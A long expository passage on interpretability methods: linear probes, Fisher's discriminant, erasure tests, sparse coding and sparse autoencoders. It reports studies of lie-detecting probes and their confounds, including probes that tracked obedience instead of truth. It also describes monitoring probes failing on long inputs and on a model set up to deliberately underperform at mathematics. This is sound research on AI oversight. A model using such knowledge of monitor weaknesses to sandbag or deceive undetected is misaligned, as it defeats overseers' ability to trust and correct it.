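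Fisher's linear discriminant looks for the direction along which two classes lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class. Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference of means. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting from each activation the mean of its own class. If we replaced every activation with its class mean, only the variation between the classes would remain, and for classes of equal size its covariance is ¼δδᵀ. Fisher's method takes this matrix as the foreground and Σ as the background, so it solves

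¼δδᵀ*w* = λΣ*w*.

Since δᵀ*w* is a single number, the left side is always a multiple of δ. For any λ other than zero, Σ*w* must therefore be a multiple of δ too, and so

*w* ∝ Σ^(−1)δ.

The foreground has rank one, so there is only one such eigenvector. It is a filter, and multiplying it by Σ gives its pattern, δ. Fisher's discriminant is therefore the filter, and the difference of means is the pattern, of the same calculation.

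Most researchers train probes with logistic regression, which chooses *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*) gives the correct labels the highest probability. Marks and Tegmark proved that this also gives the direction Σ^(−1)δ if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. With fewer examples than dimensions, some plane usually separates the classes perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression then converges to the plane with the widest gap between the classes.

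### Why a good classifier points away from the feature

Marks and Tegmark pointed out that the best classifier can miss the truth direction even when no other property is correlated with truth. This happens because a filter differs from its pattern when features aren't perpendicular.

Suppose a model represents truth along a direction at 0°, with strength 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It also represents how famous a city is, along a direction at 53°, and fame is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, so fame is unrelated to truth. There is also normally distributed noise with variance 0.25 in every direction.

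Fame cancels when we subtract the averages, so the difference of means lies at exactly 0°. Fisher's discriminant lies at −34°, almost perpendicular to the fame direction. Because a reading along −34° picks up very little fame, it classifies 95% of statements correctly, compared with 78% for a reading along 0°, which picks up a lot. Fisher's discriminant is therefore the better classifier, even though it lies farther from the direction in which the model represents truth.

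Marks and Tegmark found a large difference of this kind in LLaMA-2-13B. They trained probes on statements about cities, then used the probe directions to shift the model's activations on false statements about Spanish words. The difference of means moved the model's output 77% of the way towards its usual output for true statements, while the logistic regression direction moved it only 13%. They scaled each vector so that adding it would change its own probe's output from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This scaling makes the logistic regression vector shorter the further it points from the difference of means, which may explain part of the gap. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%, and logistic regression was better at making the model treat true statements as false.

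As a control, Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means between text with likely and unlikely endings, none of it chosen for being true or false. In the smaller model, steering with this vector moved the verdict on false statements by 70%, although as a probe it was worse than chance on some of the truth datasets. They suggest that it worked because the likely statements among the Spanish translations are nearly the same as the true ones. Successful steering on those statements is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents truth.

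The two methods can also agree closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between their directions for compassion in two models. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. Agreement may partly reflect the training settings, because when the classes are of equal size, a stronger penalty on large weights brings the logistic regression direction closer to the difference of means.

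### When another property follows the labels

The difference of means recovered the truth direction in the example only because fame was balanced across the classes. Suppose the true statements concern better-known cities, so that their average fame is higher by 1. The difference of means is then (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is 17° from the truth direction. This mixes truth and fame, and collecting more data of the same kind would not separate them.

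Fisher's discriminant barely changes, from −34° to −32°, because fame still varies widely within each class and using it would still reduce accuracy. But if fame had one fixed value for all true statements and another for all false ones, it would add no spread within the classes, and both methods would return 17°.

| Fame in the training data | Difference of means | Its accuracy | Fisher's discriminant | Its accuracy |
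|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to truth | 0° | 78% | −34° | 95% |
| Higher for true statements, varying within each class | 17° | 79% | −32° | 95% |
| Higher for true statements, fixed within each class | 17° | 99.7% | 17° | 99.7% |

Accuracy is highest in the last row, where both directions are mixtures. Applying the filter-to-pattern correction to Fisher's discriminant doesn't help in the last two rows, because it returns the difference of means, at 17°.

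*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that whatever the members of a pair share cancels out, so paired data is a partial remedy. Pairing balances the cities' fame if each city appears once in each class, but it can't remove a property that flips along with truth, like sentiment in many COPA items.

Good separation between the classes doesn't rule out a mixture either. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) knew the target feature's true direction because they built the activations artificially, with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. They measured separation as the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance within the classes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction.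 In six real language models, its correlation with how well steering worked was between 0.69 and 0.82.

However, the other features in the artificial data were active at random, regardless of class, so only sampling error could make the difference of means deviate from the feature direction. A feature that is correlated with the class can move the class means further apart, which raises the separation score but makes the direction less accurate. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that factors that occur together in a dataset may contaminate the result.

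### What accuracy proves

High accuracy on new examples shows that a linear probe can recover the label from the model's activations on texts of that kind. But as with the image models that count objects, the model might not use the labeled property, and it might not store it along the probe's direction.

Probes with very different directions can be equally accurate. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for their truth task with penalties of different strengths, and all had a training accuracy between 98% and 100%. They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each probe. A probe with a weak penalty shared about 23 of its 30 with the unpenalised probe, and the one with the strongest penalty shared about 4. They left logistic regression out of their main analysis because the features it "relies on" depended on the penalty strength, which is an arbitrary setting.

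*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows that a probe can work well on a model without matching the corresponding direction in that model. A probe for harmful requests, trained on a base model, worked about as well on two models derived from it, although the direction had rotated by up to 35°.

A flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising the task. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

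| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network's extra 0.1 points could easily come from memorisation. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe can't use the activations to predict random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The labels are random, but they depend only on the word, and activations usually carry a lot of information about the current word.

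Control tasks miss a bigger risk for linear probes on concepts, which is that the probe reads a different property from the intended one. A probe that reads "close association" instead of truth could be very selective, because it hasn't memorised anything. A better control tests for the property the probe is suspected of reading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position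 as the whole explanation, but the probes could still be reading some other unintended property.

### Lie detectors that tracked obedience

Recent lie detectors show how much the training data matters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Earth is a globe. The models answered once as ordinary assistants and once in a role such as "a staunch flat-earther". The researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly as an assistant and wrongly in the role.

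Von Klinski and colleagues then measured how well existing probes ranked the true answers above the false ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random true answer ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. With each answer under the prompt that produced it, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the prompt alone was enough to predict the label, so they also placed both the true and the false answers under the flat-earther's prompt.

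Another test set truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and the wrong answer came in square ones. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same role for both answers | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
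| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 is far below what guessing would produce, so that probe reliably detected something, which on this test was the opposite of truth. It had by far the largest training set, with 129,776 responses. In the training data for most of these probes, the true answer was probably also the one the model was supposed to give. This resembles the last row of the fame example, with obedience in place of fame.

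Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe in the table. They added training questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed this data to break the link between truth and obedience. The improvement on the role-play answers is better evidence, since those roles were not in the training data. But they expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confound tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers appeared under the same role.

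*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the same Llama model, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked well on the others. But they were close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to suit the user. A probe trained on every kind of data at once did well on all of them, so the earlier failures don't rule out a general direction.

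They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes was a mediocre guide to whether one would work on the other's data (*R*² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance of the test data predicted it almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98). This weighted cosine,

*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / √(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A · *w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B),

is the correlation between the two probes' readings on that data, so it makes sense that it predicts their performance. Two filters can point in quite different directions and still give nearly the same readings, if they differ mainly where the activations hardly vary.

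Probes for other concepts have similar trouble. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade the proficiency of language learners. The probes' average agreement with the true grades fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on collections of texts they hadn't trained on, where they barely beat the baseline. The study suggests they had partly learned to recognize the texts' language and topic.

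### Erasing a direction

An erasure test removes a direction from the activations while the model runs and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The result can depend on whether the researcher removes the filter or the pattern. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess once the class means coincide. Projecting out a single direction makes the means coincide only if that direction is δ, the difference between them.

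In the example where fame is unrelated to truth, projecting out the difference of means reduces any linear probe to chance, but projecting out Fisher's discriminant leaves enough information for a new probe to reach 61% accuracy. A researcher who erased the probe's direction and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use truth.

One response is to train a probe, project out its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat. Ying and colleagues used this method, called iterative nullspace projection, to extract five perpendicular directions that each predicted truth well across many kinds of data. This doesn't show that the model has five general truth features, because in the fame example, which has only one truth feature, a second, perpendicular probe performs above chance even after the first probe's direction is projected out.

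Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along the directions they extracted and measured how much higher the log-probability of correct answers to factual questions was than that of incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of data increased this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, and a test of only factual questions may favour directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

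Tiwari and colleagues describe earlier work on amnesic probing, in which researchers erased the information that probes had found and measured the effect on the model's task performance. How well a probe could read a property didn't necessarily predict how much the task depended on it. In Tiwari and colleagues' own experiment, the truth direction did affect the output. Erasing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's True/False answers, while erasing 16 random SAE entries flipped 0.7%.

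It is less clear that the model uses the probe's direction as a representation of truth. Removing the 16 entries most important to both the probe and the model changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had been instructed to deceive, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal mostly took away a push towards answering "True", whether or not that answer was correct.

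An erasure test is conclusive only if it removes all of the target property and nothing else. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, some of the property may have survived, or later layers may have recovered it from other tokens. If the behaviour does change, the erased direction may have mixed the target property with others, and the change may come from losing one of those.

### What labels are good for

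The case for probes is still strong. Labels specify the concept before the search begins, which no unsupervised method can do. Schouten and Bloem, for example, needed labels after their search to pick out the useful eigenvector for COPA. Labels also let researchers build examples where the concept and a suspected confound disagree, as von Klinski and colleagues did with truth and obedience.

The labels have to express the right concept, though. Ying and colleagues included a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, and they count a true statement there as a lie because it violates what the user expects. Von Klinski and colleagues would label the same statement as honest. Both choices are defensible, but a good probe for one concept would fail as a probe for the other.

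A good filter may be enough for monitoring. Detecting whether a model is lying doesn't require knowing which direction the model uses to represent truth, and the probe's tilt away from that direction makes its readings more accurate. A probe that mixes several properties also does no harm as long as those properties keep occurring together. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on falsehoods about information in the context, but the probes also detected falsehoods that models told about themselves. On politically motivated falsehoods, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

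It is more useful to compare a monitor with simpler ways of making the same prediction than with chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with a classifier that saw only surface features of the input. The probe, which used Σ^(−1)δ, peaked at 0.97, 17 points above the classifier. Its margin over chance would have made it look much better than it was.

Monitors have to work on inputs that their designers didn't choose, where the correlations they rely on tend not to hold. The harmful-request probes that still worked after a 35° rotation flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes struggled with long inputs and conversations of several turns. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes scored only 0.63 on a model that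 researchers had set up to deliberately underperform at mathematics.

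## How can sparsity identify features that covariances cannot?

As with the recorded voices, a single covariance matrix determines the feature directions only up to a rotation, even if we measure it perfectly. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and we scale each direction so that its feature has variance 1. The linear model *x* = *As* then gives the covariance matrix Σ = *AA*ᵀ. For any rotation *Q*, the dictionary *AQ* gives the same covariance matrix, because *AQQ*ᵀ*A*ᵀ = *AA*ᵀ. For example, rotating the dictionary of "cat" and "car" by 45° gives the mixtures "cat+car" and "cat−car".

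If the feature strengths follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, no other statistic can distinguish the two dictionaries. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so both dictionaries produce the same activations with the same probabilities. After whitening, the activations form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and collecting more of them doesn't change this.

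### Using more than the covariance

Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on data that aren't Gaussian. It looks for directions whose readings are independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. Suppose the strengths of "cat" and "car" vary independently, and each is zero for 90% of inputs and equally likely to be √10 or −√10 for the rest, so that its variance is 1. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but far from independent. The difference is non-zero for 18.5% of all inputs, but for 97% of the inputs where the sum is non-zero, because usually only one feature is active in those inputs and it contributes to both the sum and the difference.

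Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this is enough to find the features if they are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian and *A* is invertible. Independent readings must then be the features themselves, up to order, sign and scale. Many ICA algorithms look for the readings that are furthest from Gaussian, because adding independent features makes the result more Gaussian. One measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred reading divided by its squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. It is 10 for "cat" or "car" alone, 6.5 for their sum, and 3.7 for the sum of ten such features.

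ICA in this form needs no second set of text and can separate features that share a variance ratio. But it assumes that the features are independent and that there are no more of them than dimensions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an existing linear identifiability theorem also limits the number of features, requiring it to equal the number of dimensions, and that this excludes superposition.

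Sparse coding assumes that few features are active at once, which allows more features than dimensions. In 1996, Olshausen and Field applied it to small patches of natural photographs to find a dictionary of patterns that could rebuild each patch from a few entries. The entries were short edges, each with its own position and orientation, similar to the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

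PCA on patches of photographs returns waves that stretch across the whole patch. Photographs have roughly the same statistics everywhere, so the covariance between two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are approximately waves. An edge is a sum of many waves that line up at one place, but the covariance matrix contains no information about this alignment.

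### Three lines in a plane

Sparsity also identifies the features in the example where the ratio method failed, with "French" at 0°, "formal" at 60° and "legal" at 120°. If the features' strengths are Gaussian, the background activations form a round cloud, which two perpendicular features could also produce.

Now suppose that only one feature is active at a time, each on a third of the tokens, and that its strength when active has mean 0 and variance 3. Each feature still has its background variance of 1, and the features are still uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is unchanged. But every activation now lies on one of three lines through the origin, at 0°, 60° and 120°, so a plot of the activations shows the features' directions.

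The ratio method returned a direction at 30° when "French" and "formal" became more variable. In the sparse version, the activations on those two lines spread out further, but none lies at 30°. A dictionary with entries at 30° and 120° could still describe every activation, but it would need two entries for each point on the "French" or "formal" line, where the true dictionary needs one.

This stops working if two features can be active at once, because activations can then fall anywhere in the plane, and any two different directions can describe them all. With more dimensions, several features can be active at once without causing this problem. In four dimensions, for example, each pair of active features spans a plane, and the planes that share a feature meet along that feature's direction.

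### When is the sparse description unique?

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a theorem based on this idea. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most *k* out of *m* features, with no noise. They also assume that the dictionary satisfies the "spark condition", which means that two different combinations of up to *k* features never produce the same activation. This requires every set of 2*k* feature directions to be linearly independent, so the activation space must have at least 2*k* dimensions. The pentagon from earlier fails the condition for *k* = 2, because one feature alone can produce the same activation as its two neighbours together.

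The data must also include enough combinations of features. With *k* = 1, one activation from each feature alone is enough. Suppose another dictionary of *m* entries also describes each of these *m* activations with a single entry. Each activation must then be parallel to the entry that describes it. Two activations can't share an entry, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. The activations therefore use all *m* entries, and each entry matches a true feature direction up to scale.

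For larger *k*, Hillar and Sommer show that *k* + 1 random examples of every possible set of *k* features are enough, with probability one. That comes to about 665 million examples for 1,000 features with three active at a time, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. Fewer examples might also be enough, and Hillar and Sommer expect that others can improve on these numbers.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved a uniqueness theorem in 2006 with the same number of examples, but theirs requires the rival dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too. It also requires the rival's descriptions to use every set of *k* entries at least *k* + 1 times without accidental alignments. Hillar and Sommer drop these restrictions, so any method that rebuilds such data exactly, using at most *k* of *m* entries for each example, has found the true dictionary. But a researcher has to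 know *m*, since the theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary that describes the data equally well.

Nobody can check every set of 2*k* directions in a large dictionary, so researchers often use coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If the coherence is μ, a standard result guarantees that a description with *k* active features is unique when

*k* < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The three features in the plane have μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. For 40,960 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.095, and the guarantee covers up to five. It is conservative because it depends only on the two directions that overlap most. For random dictionaries, Hillar and Sommer cite a much better bound, with the same *k* log(*m*/*k*) scaling that applies to nonlinear readout.

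However, a language model's feature directions are unlikely to be random. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that high coherence is probably unavoidable in large language models, partly because their features are correlated.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment that resembles superposition. Researchers compressed image patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix and then applied sparse coding. The resulting dictionary of directions in the compressed space looked like noise to a human viewer, but correlating the strengths of its entries with the original patches recovered the familiar edges, showing that sparse coding had found the right features.

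### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation, which is too slow for the billions of tokens that researchers use with language models. An SAE trains a small network to predict the answer instead. It works as follows:

1. The encoder computes *z* = ReLU(*W*_e*x* + *b*_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one latent. There are usually several times as many latents as dimensions.
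2. The decoder computes the reconstruction *x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d. The columns of *W*_d are the learned dictionary.
3. The loss measures the squared reconstruction error and adds a penalty on the strengths: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …), where λ sets how strongly to favour sparsity.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss over many activations.

The rows of *W*_e act as filters and the columns of *W*_d as patterns, so researchers should look for feature directions in the decoder.

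The penalty in step 3 is called the L1 penalty. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that number the same, so gradient descent can't use it. Barez and colleagues explain that training must also keep the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, without making the description any sparser.

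The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small. If a single latent with the right direction describes an activation of strength *a*, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is *a* − λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest entries of *z* for each activation, but the researcher has to choose *k*.

### Why the theorems don't carry over

The uniqueness theorems apply to any method that finds an exact sparse description, but an SAE may not find one even when one exists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a wider dictionary gives more candidate directions but doesn't show that they are the model's features, and that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the assumptions are false.

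Determining which latents are active is difficult because the encoder has only one pass. Suppose "French" is active at strength 1 in the plane with three features. A filter along "formal" reads 0.5, even though "formal" is absent. A filter that does not respond to "French" has to be perpendicular to it, but that filter responds equally to "formal" and "legal". No linear filter isolates "formal", so the encoder depends on ReLU or TopK to remove the false readings.

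Orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method, picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtracts what that entry explains, and repeats the search on the remainder. After subtracting "French", it would find nothing left for "formal" to explain.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters using noiseless 768-dimensional data built from 4,096 random directions. They trained several SAEs on the data from different random starting points and matched the latents of each pair of SAEs. For each activation, they divided the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in either. They repeated the comparison after replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit.

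| Type of SAE | Reconstruction error | Agreement with its own encoder | Agreement with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| TopK, strengths of either sign | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Either sign, five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

In the second row, the SAEs had learned similar dictionaries, but their encoders couldn't use them consistently. An encoder that refines its output over five steps solved this. The SAE in the last row also had a penalty for poorly separated directions, but adding that penalty alone had made almost no difference. Plain TopK did badly partly because Nelson and colleagues gave the true features both positive and negative strengths, while a TopK latent normally represents only one sign.

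Two runs could agree on the wrong dictionary, so agreement doesn't prove that they recovered the true features, but this seems unlikely when the reconstruction error is 0.001 on data built this way. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error but also reduced agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is the optimisation.

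They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable descriptions, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs. Their guarantee of near-identifiability requires low reconstruction error, nearly orthogonal directions among latents that are active together, and varied data in which no two latents always occur together.

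Gradient descent can also stop at a solution where one latent mixes two features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features, here called "cat" and "car", that are never active together. The SAE has two latents and keeps only the stronger one. Suppose the first latent responds equally to both features, its decoder column points halfway between them, and the second latent never becomes active. The SAE then reconstructs both a "cat" activation of (1, 0) and a "car" activation of (0, 1) as (0.5, 0.5).

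This is a poor solution, since one latent for each feature would reconstruct both perfectly. But the gradient is zero, because any small change to the decoder that improves the reconstruction of "cat" worsens that of "car", and the second latent is never active, so it gets no gradient. The learned direction is "cat+car", the same mixture that a covariance method might return.

Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. When an SAE has spare latents, many settings of its weights give a perfect reconstruction, but only some match the features. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. It improved recovery in their experiments, but it needs some reliable directions to start from.

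### What theorists have proved about sparse autoencoders

Two papers from 2025 give conditions under which SAEs recover the features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues study a simple SAE in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. It has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assume that the activations follow the linear model without noise and that the features are independent. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and positive otherwise, and the cosine between any two feature directions is zero or negative.

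They prove that when *S* approaches 1, using the true feature directions as the encoder's rows minimises the loss. Almost every activation then contains at most one feature. No other feature's direction has a positive cosine with the active one, so the other latents are zero or negative before ReLU and zero after it. The active latent recovers the feature's strength.

Recovery fails when features are active at the same time. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features lie 120° apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could recover the true strengths from the activation alone, because the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. But a better encoder would at least have found 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which, unlike the SAE's answer, reconstruct the activation perfectly.

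The condition on cosines is also restrictive. A space with *d* dimensions has room for at most 2*d* directions if no pair has a positive cosine, so 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192 features. The condition can't hold in Cui and colleagues' own simulation, which puts 200 features into 20 dimensions. Even so, each latent in the simulation responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser, which agrees with the general trend.

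Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features. This doesn't seem to hold for every SAE they consider. Suppose there are four features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with one active at a time. A ReLU SAE with latents at those angles reconstructs every activation exactly, but so does one with latents at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, which activates two latents for each feature. Without a sparsity penalty or a TopK rule to favor the first SAE, the rotation ambiguity remains.

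*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features to be active at once. It assumes that each activation is a sum of a small number of features with non-negative strengths, that features are reasonably strong when present, and that the cosine between any two feature directions is close to zero. Features must also seldom occur together. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features.

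Under these conditions, they prove that the features are identifiable in a slightly weaker sense than usual. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and describes the same data must either nearly match the true one or split some of the true features into several finer ones, which add up to roughly the original direction. The theorem doesn't cover other dictionaries that violate the conditions.

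Chen and colleagues then prove that their training method, bias adaptation, finds the features. The method adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. The proof uses a simplified version with fixed biases and random Gaussian feature directions, and it assumes that the latents don't influence one another during training. With enough latents, each feature has at least one latent that ends up almost parallel to it.

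If three equally strong features are active in each input and each latent is active on 1% of inputs, the bound requires about a million latents per feature, but simulations succeeded with a few per feature. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents, which the proof doesn't account for. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so the other latents can learn something else.

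How often a latent is active also affects which features it can learn. According to the theory, a feature that appears in 0.01% of inputs needs a latent that is active on more than 0.01% of inputs and at most about 1%. Chen and colleagues therefore train several groups of latents with different target frequencies. In simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest, training with a single group recovered far fewer features once the rare ones appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. Training with several groups still recovered a good portion of them when the ratio was below 0.1.

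The limit on how often features occur together is probably the hardest condition for a language model to meet. Chen and colleagues tested it with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where 1/√*n* is about 6%. The share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. For 40,960 features, the limit would be about 0.5%. Features for French grammar and accented letters surely occur together far more often than that, and comparing covariances is also likely to give a mixture of the two. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so an SAE might still separate such a pair, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

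Researchers can also change the model so that it better meets the conditions. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE while pushing the decoder's directions towards orthogonality, so that each activation has a unique description. The features this recovers belong to the fine-tuned model, and the original model may have used different ones.

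## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features in practice?

A language model's features probably don't meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, but the early results from SAEs on real models were encouraging.

### Early comparisons

Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. To test whether the latents were easier to describe than directions found in other ways, they used a scoring procedure from OpenAI. A language model describes what texts with high readings on a direction have in common, and the score measures how well that description predicts the direction's readings. SAE latents scored higher than random directions, principal components and independent components. The researchers call the improvement significant in their Alignment Forum summary,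 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a related post, explains that scoring was expensive, so the researchers scored only the first 40 to 150 directions in each method's dictionary. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, but the first principal components are the ones with the highest variance, which are likely to blend many features. The researchers also trained ICA on 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs. In a comment on the forum summary, one of them doubted that more data would help much, because ICA can't find more directions than there are dimensions and so can't learn rare features.

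None of this affects the comparison with random directions. But a direction can be easy to describe without being a single feature. For example, a latent that combined "French" and "formal" might score highly with the description "French contracts".

### Good scores from random networks

Later studies tested how much these scores depend on what the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) whose weights were still random. The SAEs' quality scores were broadly similar to those for trained transformers, across model sizes and layers.

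A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still gives each word its own vector, so its activations reflect the structure of the text. A latent in such a network can have a clear description if it responds to one word, or to a few words that often appear together. The latent may even match a real property of the text, but the network doesn't use that property for anything.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they froze the decoder at its random starting values, so the dictionary consisted of random directions. In another, they froze the encoder weights and trained only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active. In a third, they let the decoder change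 but kept each column's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two recent types of SAE that let the number of active latents vary between tokens. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts, from a latent's description, whether the latent is active on a text, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the best latent for a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

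| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The interpretability scores with random decoders are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than some of the other results. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in those versions. When the encoder was frozen, most latents scored below 0.7.

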